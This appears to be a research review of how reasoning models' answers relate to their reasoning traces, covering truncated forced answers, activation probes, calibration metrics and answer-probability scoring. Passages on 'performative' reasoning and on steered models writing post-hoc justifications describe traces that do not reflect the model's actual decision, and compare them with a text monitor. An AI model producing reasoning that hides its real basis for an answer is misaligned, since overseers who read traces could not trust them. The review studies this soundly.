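In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces by length instead of by sentence and kept the questions that Scalena and colleagues would have dropped. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond (198 questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options). After each tenth of the trace, they ended the reasoning, let the model produce one token, and recorded the probability of every option letter.

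More text could change the answer just by being long or by looking like reasoning. To test this, the researchers replaced the trace with three kinds of text of the same length: random tokens, the beginning of a trace for another question, and the model's own trace with its tokens shuffled. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed, compared with no reasoning, when the model received text as long as its full trace.

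| Text before the answer | gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-14B, GPQA | Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | +25.1 | +32.1 | +24.1 | +26.2 |
| Random tokens | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Another question's trace | −5.7 | −18.4 | −0.2 | −14.1 |
| Its own trace, shuffled | +4.2 | +10.5 | +6.7 | +6.2 |

Length alone has almost no effect, and a reasoning trace from another question does harm. The small gain from shuffled traces may come partly from the tokens that state the answer, which shuffling doesn't remove.

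Giving a model another question's trace hurts accuracy less than the swap by Yaldiz and colleagues would suggest. On MMLU-Pro it lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 42.5% to 24.1%, but a model that copied an unrelated letter would be right only about 10% of the time. Ballon and colleagues took these traces from the beginning and cut them to length, so many would have lost their conclusion, which Yaldiz and colleagues left in.

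With the models' own traces, the average probability of the final answer rose steadily from cut to cut. Individual traces could still have jumped suddenly. If ten traces each jump from 0.2 to 1 at a different tenth of their length, their average rises by 0.08 at each tenth.

Late changes are harder to reconcile with an early jump. Over the last tenth of the trace, gpt-oss-20b's forced letter changed on 25.8% of GPQA Diamond questions and 12.7% of MMLU-Pro questions. Scalena and colleagues used the same model on the same GPQA questions and found that confidence jumped in the middle of the trace and stayed high. Their filters probably explain some of the difference.

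One of the traces that Ballon and colleagues print suggests another reason. The question asks which of four planets, labelled a to d, is densest, but the answer options list the planets in a different order, so planet c is option D. The model identified planet c as the densest well before the end and worked out the matching letter only in its last few lines. A letter forced before then could have been wrong even though the model had settled on the right planet.

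Formatting caused a larger distortion in Qwen3-8B. About 27% of its traces put an answer in a box, although the instructions asked for a bare letter. On these traces the forced letter was usually A, regardless of the question. As a result, the model's accuracy on both benchmarks fell between the 90% cut and the full trace, and its final answers averaged a probability of only about 0.73. This lower probability reflects a mismatch between the trace and the answer prompt, so it isn't evidence that Qwen3-8B is better at expressing doubt.

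Ballon and colleagues also passed partial traces from one model to another, cutting each one at a point where the first model's forced answer was wrong. When gpt-oss-120b received such traces from gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro and had to answer immediately, it was right 17.7% of the time and repeated the smaller model's wrong answer 50.9% of the time. When it could continue the reasoning first, it was right 61.1% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 23.9% of the time. As with the planted sentence, an immediate answer is better evidence of what the text contains than of what the model could work out from it.

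By the end of the trace, the probabilities had reached nearly 100%. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-20b gave its final answer an average probability of 99.9% and was right 65.7% of the time. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 98.6% and 62.5%.

This study kept wrong answers, and it found that confidence rose for both right and wrong forced answers as the models received more of their traces. Before the trace was complete, right answers had the higher average probability, by 5 to 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 10 to 30 points on MMLU-Pro. With the full trace, the difference fell to almost nothing in every model except Qwen3-8B. This is one reason researchers have tried reading confidence earlier in the trace.

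Compression alone would shrink this difference, even if the ranking stayed just as good. We would need the AUROC or PRR at each cut to show that the ranking also gets worse towards the end of the trace.

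## Reading the answer from a model's activations before it is written

Forcing an answer interrupts the trace, so the result may differ from what the model would have answered on its own. A probe avoids the interruption by reading activations that the model computes anyway. Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether the answer is right. This helps to determine whether a reasoning model lacks information about its own accuracy or has information that the answer token's probability doesn't reflect.

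### What a probe can show

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, also called hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

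$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant.

To read a model's choice on questions like the one about the train, researchers let it answer many questions and record its activations at some point before each answer. They label each record with the letter the model then chose, train a probe to predict that letter from the activations on some of the questions, and test it on the others. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The labels determine what the probe predicts. In the first attempt at the train question, the model answered A, but the right answer was B. A probe trained on the model's choices should output A, while a probe trained on whether each answer was right should output a low probability that the answer is right.

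A probe that works on new questions shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably detect that a question mentions a train, although the train is irrelevant to subtracting the two times. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. A complex enough probe might also compute the label on its own, which is one reason researchers keep probes small.

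### Three readings of an unfinished trace

*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the part of the trace written so far. It tests DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on four-option questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its errors marked.

- An attention probe reads one layer's activations at every token so far.
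- A forced answer gives a probability for each letter.
- A text monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace and names the letter the model seems to be heading for. Its instructions are not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favour an answer.

The monitor has access only to the text, while the other two readings use the model's internal state. If those two predict the final answer before the monitor can, the activations contain an answer that the trace doesn't yet show. The paper's term for such reasoning is *performative*.

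An attention probe takes a weighted average of the activations, $\sum_i a_i h_i$, and applies a linear classifier to the result. The weights $a_i$ are the softmax of the scores $q^\top h_i$, where $q$ is a learned vector.

On MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final letter with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the text. A linear probe reading one token at a time reached 31.9%, where chance is about 28%. The answer therefore seems to be readable only at certain tokens. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, which the paper presents as evidence that the probe doesn't solve the questions itself. This is a weak check, since no classifier can learn to predict random labels on new questions. The probe's simplicity is a better reason to think that it reads an answer the model has already computed.

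On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. The paper compares how fast accuracy grows along the trace. The table shows the average absolute difference in growth rate from the monitor, so a value near zero means that a method's accuracy grew at about the same rate as the monitor's.

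| Model and dataset | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose GPQA-Diamond values are more than half of its MMLU-Redux values. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, so poor transfer could partly explain their lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b). But forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern.

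A likely explanation is that MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, which a model can do in one forward pass, while many GPQA-Diamond questions need several steps that the model must write down. The effect of model size fits this explanation, since larger models can recall more. Among smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the best probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion.

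Individual traces differ even on the easier questions. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or higher throughout. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in B stayed above 90%. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher in only 124 of 514 traces.

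In another example, the question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the trace went through the options. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. A model can therefore change its answer after a high-confidence probe prediction, just as it can after a confident forced answer.

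The traces that were confident throughout also contained fewer reconsiderations, realisations and corrections, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045 in DeepSeek-R1's other traces. This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' finding that words of doubt were about equally common before and after the answer settled, because they compared positions within a trace rather than whole traces. *Reasoning Theater* also looked at positions within traces, and found that shifts in the probe's confidence were not consistently linked to reconsiderations, realisations or corrections.

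The result on easy questions also leaves unclear whether the probe detects the right answer or the answer the model will choose. A strong model gets most of these questions right, so the two are usually the same letter, and a probe that detects one would give almost the same results as a probe that detects the other. The answer is available early in both cases, but only a probe that detects the model's choice would show that the model has already made it.

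### Forecasts made with and without reasoning

The most direct way to test how much an answer depends on its reasoning trace is to remove the trace. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model built to forecast news events. A typical question is which court will hold the first hearing in a particular case. The prompt usually includes summaries of news articles, and the answer is a few words of free text.

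For each question, the researchers sampled ten ordinary responses and ten forced ones, in which they inserted an empty reasoning block and opened the answer tag. The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from a different news source. The model's stated confidence also changed little. Its rank correlation with and without reasoning was 0.90 across the test questions.

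Reasoning did affect the probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues computed the eight most probable answers after an empty reasoning block, then looked at the same answer position after the model's own trace. The leading candidate had a higher probability after the trace on 67% of questions, as implicit answer conditioning predicts. The share of matching answers was also 67%, but that is a separate measure and may cover different questions. On the remaining third, the leading probability didn't rise. For some of those questions, it may already have been close to one, since in about a third of cases nearly all the probability was on one answer before any reasoning.

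Despite the extra certainty, free reasoning was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate than forced answering on the test questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the list of candidates, so the model couldn't have found it by weighing them more carefully.

These results are consistent with the model choosing its answer before reasoning on about two thirds of questions. On the other third, the answer after reasoning usually differed from the immediate answer. On the newest questions, the two differed 44% of the time. This is evidence against extending the claim to all forecasts, because the two answers should nearly always agree if the reasoning only justified a choice already made.

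Some of the disagreement is probably sampling variation. When the researchers ran a related model with 8 billion parameters at ten temperatures, between 30% and 66% of its reasoned answers matched the most common one. A 67% match could therefore be close to the limit for any single attempt, with or without reasoning. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in size.

One would also expect reasoning to add little to forecasting from supplied articles, because much of the task is picking out a name from the prompt. The 8B model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and only 26–33% of the time when they didn't. On mathematical problems, by contrast, Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer nearly always changed during the trace.

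Forecasts sometimes changed without a corresponding change in the wording of the trace. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the 8B model's prompts. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of these the trace changed no more than it would between two attempts at the same prompt. They compared traces by overlapping words and characters, so they could have missed a small but important edit. Still, the result suggests that evidence in the prompt can sometimes affect a forecast without passing through the written reasoning.

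### An available answer can still change

A forced answer or a probe shows that an answer is available before reasoning, but the answer is fixed only if the trace can't change it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for both in five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Each task had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Their probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

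The researchers then took 50 correct responses per model and task and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it slightly to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answer changed: reasoning removed | Answer changed: wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
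| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4%, 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social conduct | 89.8%, 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports plausibility | 77.8%, 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4%, 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

On the anachronism task, the model needs no reasoning and the probe predicts its answer almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changes the answer 70% of the time. This is consistent with the trace-swapping results of Yaldiz and colleagues, because a model can have an answer before it reasons and still take its final answer from the trace. On the sports task, the probe also predicts the answer well, but removing the reasoning changes about half of the answers. A probe can therefore succeed even when the model would answer differently without its trace.

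The probe was least accurate on logical deduction in all five models, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning also generally helped most on that task, so part of the answer is probably computed while the model writes.

To test whether the models use the information the probe reads, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. This technique, called steering, changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. The reasoning traces sometimes changed to support the new answer. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. Because the researchers also steered the answer token itself, they may have changed some answers directly, without changing any earlier decision. An experiment that stopped steering before the final line could separate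 the two effects.

The same tests gave much weaker results on gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the study trained to reason at length. Its probes were considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model's answer depends more on the tokens of its trace, though steering may work less well in such a model. The strong evidence for early answers in instruction-tuned models therefore may not apply to reasoning models.

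In a smaller study, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash is 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The model wrongly recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, although the car has to be at the car wash. Jo then tried to read the choice from the model's activations just before it was written, using a second language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second model output "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and 5 of 6 that recommended driving, compared with 17% of unrelated prompts.

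Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But the reader identified "drive" in only 3 of the 6 driving responses, even when its input included the recommendation. It may be poor at recognising "drive", and if so, the earlier "walk" readings are weak evidence of what the model was about to choose.

### Reading correctness instead of the choice

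The probes so far predict which answer the model will give, and a wrong answer can be as easy to predict as a right one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on correctness. They worked with six open-weight reasoning models, three sets of mathematical problems and one set of logic problems:

1. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece ended with a candidate answer.
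2. Another language model extracted the candidate and judged it against the answer key.
3. The probe received the last layer's activations at the end of the piece and learned to predict the judgement.

The selected probe was often linear. For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on the logic problems. ECE across all models and datasets was between 0.01 and 0.14, much better than answer-token probabilities near one would give. The probe could also anticipate an answer before the model wrote it. On MATH, its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at its best. A probe on the corresponding model without reasoning training did much worse.

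The probes didn't always transfer to new material. The one trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.56 on the logic problems, close to chance. The one trained on MATH ranked answers to the harder AIME problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its ECE was 0.28. A probe may need new labelled examples whenever the questions change.

A later study, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared a linear probe with answer-token probability on factual questions, using Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Ministral family. The probe, trained on 10,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, read the last token before the answer.

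On other TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-14B's answer-token probability had an ECE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.636. The model was right 72.9% of the time, which, combined with that ECE, implies an average answer-token probability of about 0.98. The probe had an ECE of 0.015 and ranked answers better than the model's verbalised confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.825. For the Ministral model, the answer-token probability had an AUROC of 0.569 and an ECE of 0.302, while the probe's ECE was 0.023. The activations one token before the answer therefore contained a good deal of information about accuracy that the answer token's probability barely reflected.

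Most of this information was about the question, not the particular answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right answers only with wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for the Ministral model. Choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most common answer.

A probe's score can separate right answers from wrong ones well overall without separating them within any single question. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten attempts right on one question and one out of ten right on another, and a probe gives 0.9 to every attempt at the first and 0.1 to every attempt at the second. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 81, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. The overall AUROC is 0.90, but within each question it is 0.5. In Finlay and colleagues' terms, such a probe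 estimates the chance of success given the question, and its estimate does not depend on the trace.

In the forecasting model, probes that read the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, also predicted correctness, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues chose for its calibration read activations late in the trace. Its AUROC was 0.756, almost the same as the 0.758 for the model's verbalised confidence, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093.

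The probe also outperformed log-probability on competition mathematics. When Qwen3-8B wrote out solutions with its reasoning mode off, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 just before the boxed answer, compared with 0.752 for the log-probability of the whole response. However, those problems vary widely in difficulty, so part of the probe's score may again come from telling hard problems from easy ones.

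*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates information about a question's difficulty from information about a particular attempt, in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Activations from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions of success across questions once question difficulty was taken into account. They could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which suggests that they contain some information about the particular attempt before the answer is written.

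These results are good evidence that reasoning models have some information about their accuracy. It is less clear whether a model "knows" when it is right, as the title by Zhang and colleagues puts it. The probe learned which activation patterns go with mistakes from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and the language model may never have learned to use those patterns.

Some of the information is also visible without the activations. Xi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on trace length, expressions of hesitation, verbalised confidence and token probability. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.858 and an ECE of 0.042. On the three other sets of factual questions, its average ECE rose to 0.332, while the probe's ECE stayed between 0.014 and 0.078.

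A model can learn to state a probe's score as its confidence. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in Qwen3-14B's traces with the probe's score and fine-tuned the model's base version on the edited traces. On the three other sets, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that its probe missed what the paper calls capability gaps more often than near misses, even though the probe was calibrated overall. The paper counted a failed trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct at the final step.

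Repeated mistakes are particularly hard for a probe to detect. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. Sampling more answers wouldn't have exposed these errors either.

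## Thinking models whose answer probabilities still carry information

In some models, the answer token remains informative after reasoning. Singal gave four vision-language models the same questions and found that, in one of them, uncertainty at the answer still helped identify mistakes after a full reasoning trace. Studies of text models have also used the answer's probability to choose between responses or withhold doubtful ones.

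### Four models on the same questions

The questions come from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. In its adversarial version, the questions whose answer is "no" are about objects that often appear with the ones in the picture. One might be whether there is a fork in a photo of a laid table that has none. Singal used 1,000 of these adversarial questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no", and had the models always take the most probable next token.

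The score is the average entropy of the answer's tokens. Singal tests whether this score identifies false positives, which are "yes" answers about objects that aren't there. The AUROC is the chance that a random false "yes" has higher entropy than a random correct "yes". Trace entropy is the same average over the reasoning trace's tokens.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrote a trace | No clear answer | False positives | AUROC: answer entropy | AUROC: trace entropy |
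|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 87.4% | 0% | 0% | 51 | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71.0% | 100% | 22% | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 86.4% | 99% | 1% | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.2% | 50% | 1% | 40 | 0.675 | 0.608 |

Answer entropy separates true from false "yes" answers very well in the Qwen model that answers directly, but no better than chance in the Thinking version. It still separates them moderately well in GLM, which also reasons on almost every question.

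InternVL3 reasoned on only half the questions, so its AUROC of 0.675 covers both direct and reasoned answers. On the 284 "yes" answers that followed a trace, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.602, almost the same as that of trace entropy. Whether InternVL3 reasoned at all was more informative. Its "yes" answers were false 13.1% of the time without a trace and 6.0% of the time with one.

### Why the comparison covers only "yes" answers

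When Singal compared the Thinking model's false positives with all its other answers, the AUROC of answer entropy fell to 0.392. This happened because the model is more confident when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", whether or not it is right. Every false positive is a "yes", so it tends to have lower entropy than the "no" answers in the comparison. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model is more confident when it reports objects that aren't there.

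The published rates imply that the Thinking model gave 401 correct "yes" answers and 344 "no" answers. A false "yes" had higher entropy than a correct "yes" in about 49% of pairs. The overall figure of 0.392 implies that a false "yes" had higher entropy than a "no" in only about 28% of pairs. Comparing "yes" answers only with each other removes the effect of the "no" answers.

Singal treats the restriction as a diagnostic and advises against relying on it in deployment, where nobody knows the right answer. But a deployed system could still use separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" answers, since this requires only the model's own answer. This would help with a model like GLM, but not with the Qwen Thinking model on POPE, because answer entropy predicts correctness no better than chance even among that model's "yes" answers.

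### Whether training explains the difference

Singal concludes that whether a model's answer probabilities lose their information about accuracy depends on how the model was trained. Qwen's Thinking model and GLM both write a trace before nearly every answer, so the presence of a trace can't explain why only one of them loses this information. Singal suggests that GLM's training encourages it to commit to an answer while still uncertain, whereas Qwen's encourages it to reason until the answer is settled.

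The difference between these two models is probably real, although each has few false positives. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.59 for the Qwen Thinking model and 0.62 to 0.81 for GLM. For InternVL3's reasoned answers, which include only 17 false positives, the interval is about 0.46 to 0.75. This interval is compatible with both chance and GLM's result, so it isn't evidence of a third pattern.

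Errors in the benchmark add to the uncertainty. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the 500 images behind POPE and found that 2.2% of the adversarial "no" labels were wrong and another 7.3% were ambiguous. At the 2.2% rate, about 11 of Singal's 500 "no" questions concern an object that is visible. A model that correctly answers "yes" to all of them gains 11 apparent false positives, nearly a third of the Qwen Thinking model's total. More of the "yes" labels are wrong (9.3%), so some answers that count as correct are really mistakes. However, all four models were scored against the same labels, and the Instruct model still reached 0.899.

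A more serious problem is that the Qwen Thinking model gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions. The rate was 31.4% for questions about absent objects and 12.8% for those about present ones. Most of these failures followed long traces, with an average length of 124 tokens and an entropy of 0.338, compared with 60 tokens and 0.218 for correct "yes" answers. The AUROC therefore tended to exclude the questions the model was most uncertain about. The Instruct model answered every question, and GLM answered nearly all.

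Part of the drop from 0.899 to 0.492 could come from this selection. If the Thinking model had been forced to answer "yes" or "no" to the missing questions, its answers might have had high entropy and often been wrong. Recomputing the Instruct model's AUROC on the 779 questions the Thinking model answered would show how much the selection matters.

Rounding could also have reduced the AUROC, because both Qwen models ran in BF16. But the same Thinking model reached 0.662 on another benchmark at the same precision, so rounding is probably not the whole explanation. Singal also suggests that sampling, instead of always taking the most probable token, might restore the signal. This is less likely because Yaldiz and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and still found nearly all answer-token probabilities above 0.99, though they tested text models.

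Even if the difference between Qwen and GLM is real, training may not be the cause. The models come from different developers and also differ in architecture and answer format. GLM puts its answer in a box, which could change what an average over answer tokens measures. The two Qwen models are a closer match, but they also had different post-training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of turning reasoning on in a single model. A cleaner test would train one base model in two ways and measure both versions with the same prompt and answer format.

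Refusing some questions worked better for the Instruct model, which answers directly, than for the Thinking model. Singal raised the Thinking model's accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8% this way, but most of the gain came from no longer counting unclear answers as wrong, which alone raised accuracy to 91.1%. Also refusing the fifth of answers with the longest traces added 2.7 percentage points and left 62.7% of questions answered. At almost the same coverage, the Instruct model reached 96.7% using only answer entropy.

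### Harder questions

The Qwen Thinking model's answer entropy separated wrong from right answers better on two other benchmarks. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions about illusions, edited images and charts. VQAv2 asks more varied questions about photographs, and Singal used 300 of its questions. The POPE and HallusionBench rows below compare false with correct "yes" answers, while the VQAv2 rows compare all wrong with all right answers. Accuracy in the first two rows excludes unclear answers.

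| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC: answer entropy | AUROC: trace entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 91.1% | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| HallusionBench | 76.9% | 0.662 | 0.764 |
| VQAv2, yes/no | 73% | 0.668 | 0.739 |
| VQAv2, numbers | 65% | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| VQAv2, free-form | 65% | 0.467 | 0.733 |

Singal's explanation is that the reasoning trace doesn't always settle the answer to a difficult question. This may also have happened when Welch and colleagues tested a Thinking model on MMMU-Pro-Vision.

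Difficulty can't be the only factor, because the number and free-form questions were equally hard for the model but gave very different results. Some of that difference may be chance, since each group has fewer than 100 questions. The Instruct model also reached only 0.627 on HallusionBench, so there was much less signal for reasoning to remove there than on POPE.

Singal's pooled results complicate the explanation further. When Singal combined the "yes" answers from POPE and HallusionBench, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.432, lower than on either benchmark alone. More than half of the pairs of false and correct answers in the combined data take one answer from each benchmark. For the AUROC to be this low, false answers on HallusionBench must usually have had lower entropy than correct answers on POPE. The published counts imply that they had higher entropy in at most a third of such pairs.

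The harder benchmark therefore didn't make the model uniformly less certain of its answers. Most traces may have fully determined the answer, while a minority left it uncertain and more often led to mistakes. That would produce a moderate AUROC within HallusionBench even if the model was extremely confident in its typical answer. It also means an entropy threshold chosen on one benchmark could fail badly on the other.

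### Choosing between responses to the same question

In text models, the answer's probability can help to pick one response from several. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, sampled six responses per question from three reasoning models and kept the one with the highest score. The score adds two log-probabilities:

$$\text{score}(r, y) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid a, r, x).$$

The first term is the log-probability of the whole trace $r$ given the question $x$. The second is the log-probability of the answer $y$ given the question, the trace and an additional instruction $a$. To compute it, the researchers take the answer from the response, then give a model the trace with a new prompt that asks for the final answer and includes five examples. The second term is therefore not the log-probability the answer had when the model first wrote it.

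The full score is also poor evidence about answer tokens, because the trace term dominates it. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the trace term averaged −419 for right responses and −587 for wrong ones, while the answer term averaged −2.2 and −4.6. Each extra token lowers the trace term, so the sum tends to be higher for short traces.

Leang and colleagues also selected responses using each term alone. The next table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent, on GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. The first two models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

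| How the response is chosen | GPQA: R1-Llama-8B | GPQA: R1-Qwen-7B | GPQA: Qwen3-8B | MATH: R1-Llama-8B | MATH: R1-Qwen-7B | MATH: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 42.9 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 65.6 | 72.8 | 80.4 |
| Most common answer | 42.1 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 66.3 | 73.9 | 80.4 |
| Trace term only | 47.0 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 79.2 |
| Answer term only | 49.0 | 53.2 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 80.1 |
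| Both terms | 47.3 | 52.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 80.6 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the answer term alone improves accuracy by more than 6 points over an average response in all three models, and slightly outperforms the full score. On MATH-500, it improves one model's accuracy by 2 points and doesn't help the other two. The GPQA result is good evidence that an answer's probability after reasoning can carry information about correctness.

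But these answer probabilities are far below one. An average log-probability of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.11, and −4.6 to about 0.01. The new prompt may be one reason, since it can make other wordings or formats of the answer more likely. Leang and colleagues also assign −10 to any response without an answer. Such a response is always wrong, so the term may work partly by avoiding unfinished responses.

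Leang and colleagues report that a different, often smaller model can compute the answer term with little change in the accuracy of the full score. They take this as a sign that the term measures how well the trace supports the answer, which would fit the view that models extract their answers from the trace. This evidence is weaker because the trace term dominates the score. If the answer term rarely determines which response scores highest, replacing it will rarely change the result. Repeating the test with the answer term alone would be more informative.

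### Withholding doubtful answers

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, used the answer's probability to decide whether a model should answer. They tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Every answer is a three-digit number from 000 to 999, and its score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, excluding the reasoning trace.

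The researchers set each reasoning trace to a fixed length between 500 and 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit, they ended the reasoning and made it answer. They then tried three rules for accepting answers: accept all of them, only those with a probability above 0.5, or only those above 0.95.

Higher thresholds generally made the accepted answers more accurate, so the probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones. At the highest threshold, the models answered few questions after short traces but got most of those right. Longer traces led them to answer more questions, sometimes with lower accuracy.

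Jurayj and colleagues also scored the models under "Jeopardy odds", where a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and no answer earns nothing. A threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores. This is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy that the probabilities carry information, because a model that gets fewer than half the problems right would improve its score even by withholding answers at random. With an accuracy of 30%, for example, it loses an average of 0.4 points per question if it always answers, but only 0.2 if it answers a randomly chosen half of the questions.

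Many of these answers came from unfinished traces, so they resemble the forced answers in truncation experiments more than the answers a model gives when it stops by itself. After 500 tokens on an AIME problem, a model often has no result to report, and a low probability can reflect that. For most of the models that Ballon and colleagues tested, the difference in probability between right and wrong answers nearly vanished once the trace was complete. The study by Jurayj and colleagues therefore supports using answer probabilities when a length limit cuts the reasoning short, but it is weaker evidence for using them when the model stops by itself.

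### One answer scored under different prompts

Singal, Leang and colleagues, and Jurayj and colleagues all measure confidence at the answer, but the text before the answer and the formula for the score differ. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the preceding text can matter. They tested five instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. Each model first gave an answer and stated the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after three different texts:

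- **Bare question:** the user's message contains the question and "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer.
- **Answer slot:** the user's message contains only the question, and the model's reply begins with "Answer:".
- **Original prompt:** the user's message asks for a best guess and its probability, and the model's reply begins with "Guess:", as it did when the model produced the answer.

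The average AUROC of the token probability was 0.568 after the bare question, 0.549 in the answer slot and 0.757 after the original prompt. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. On average, stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probability after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Which measure did better changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in eight of them the change was larger than statistical uncertainty could explain.

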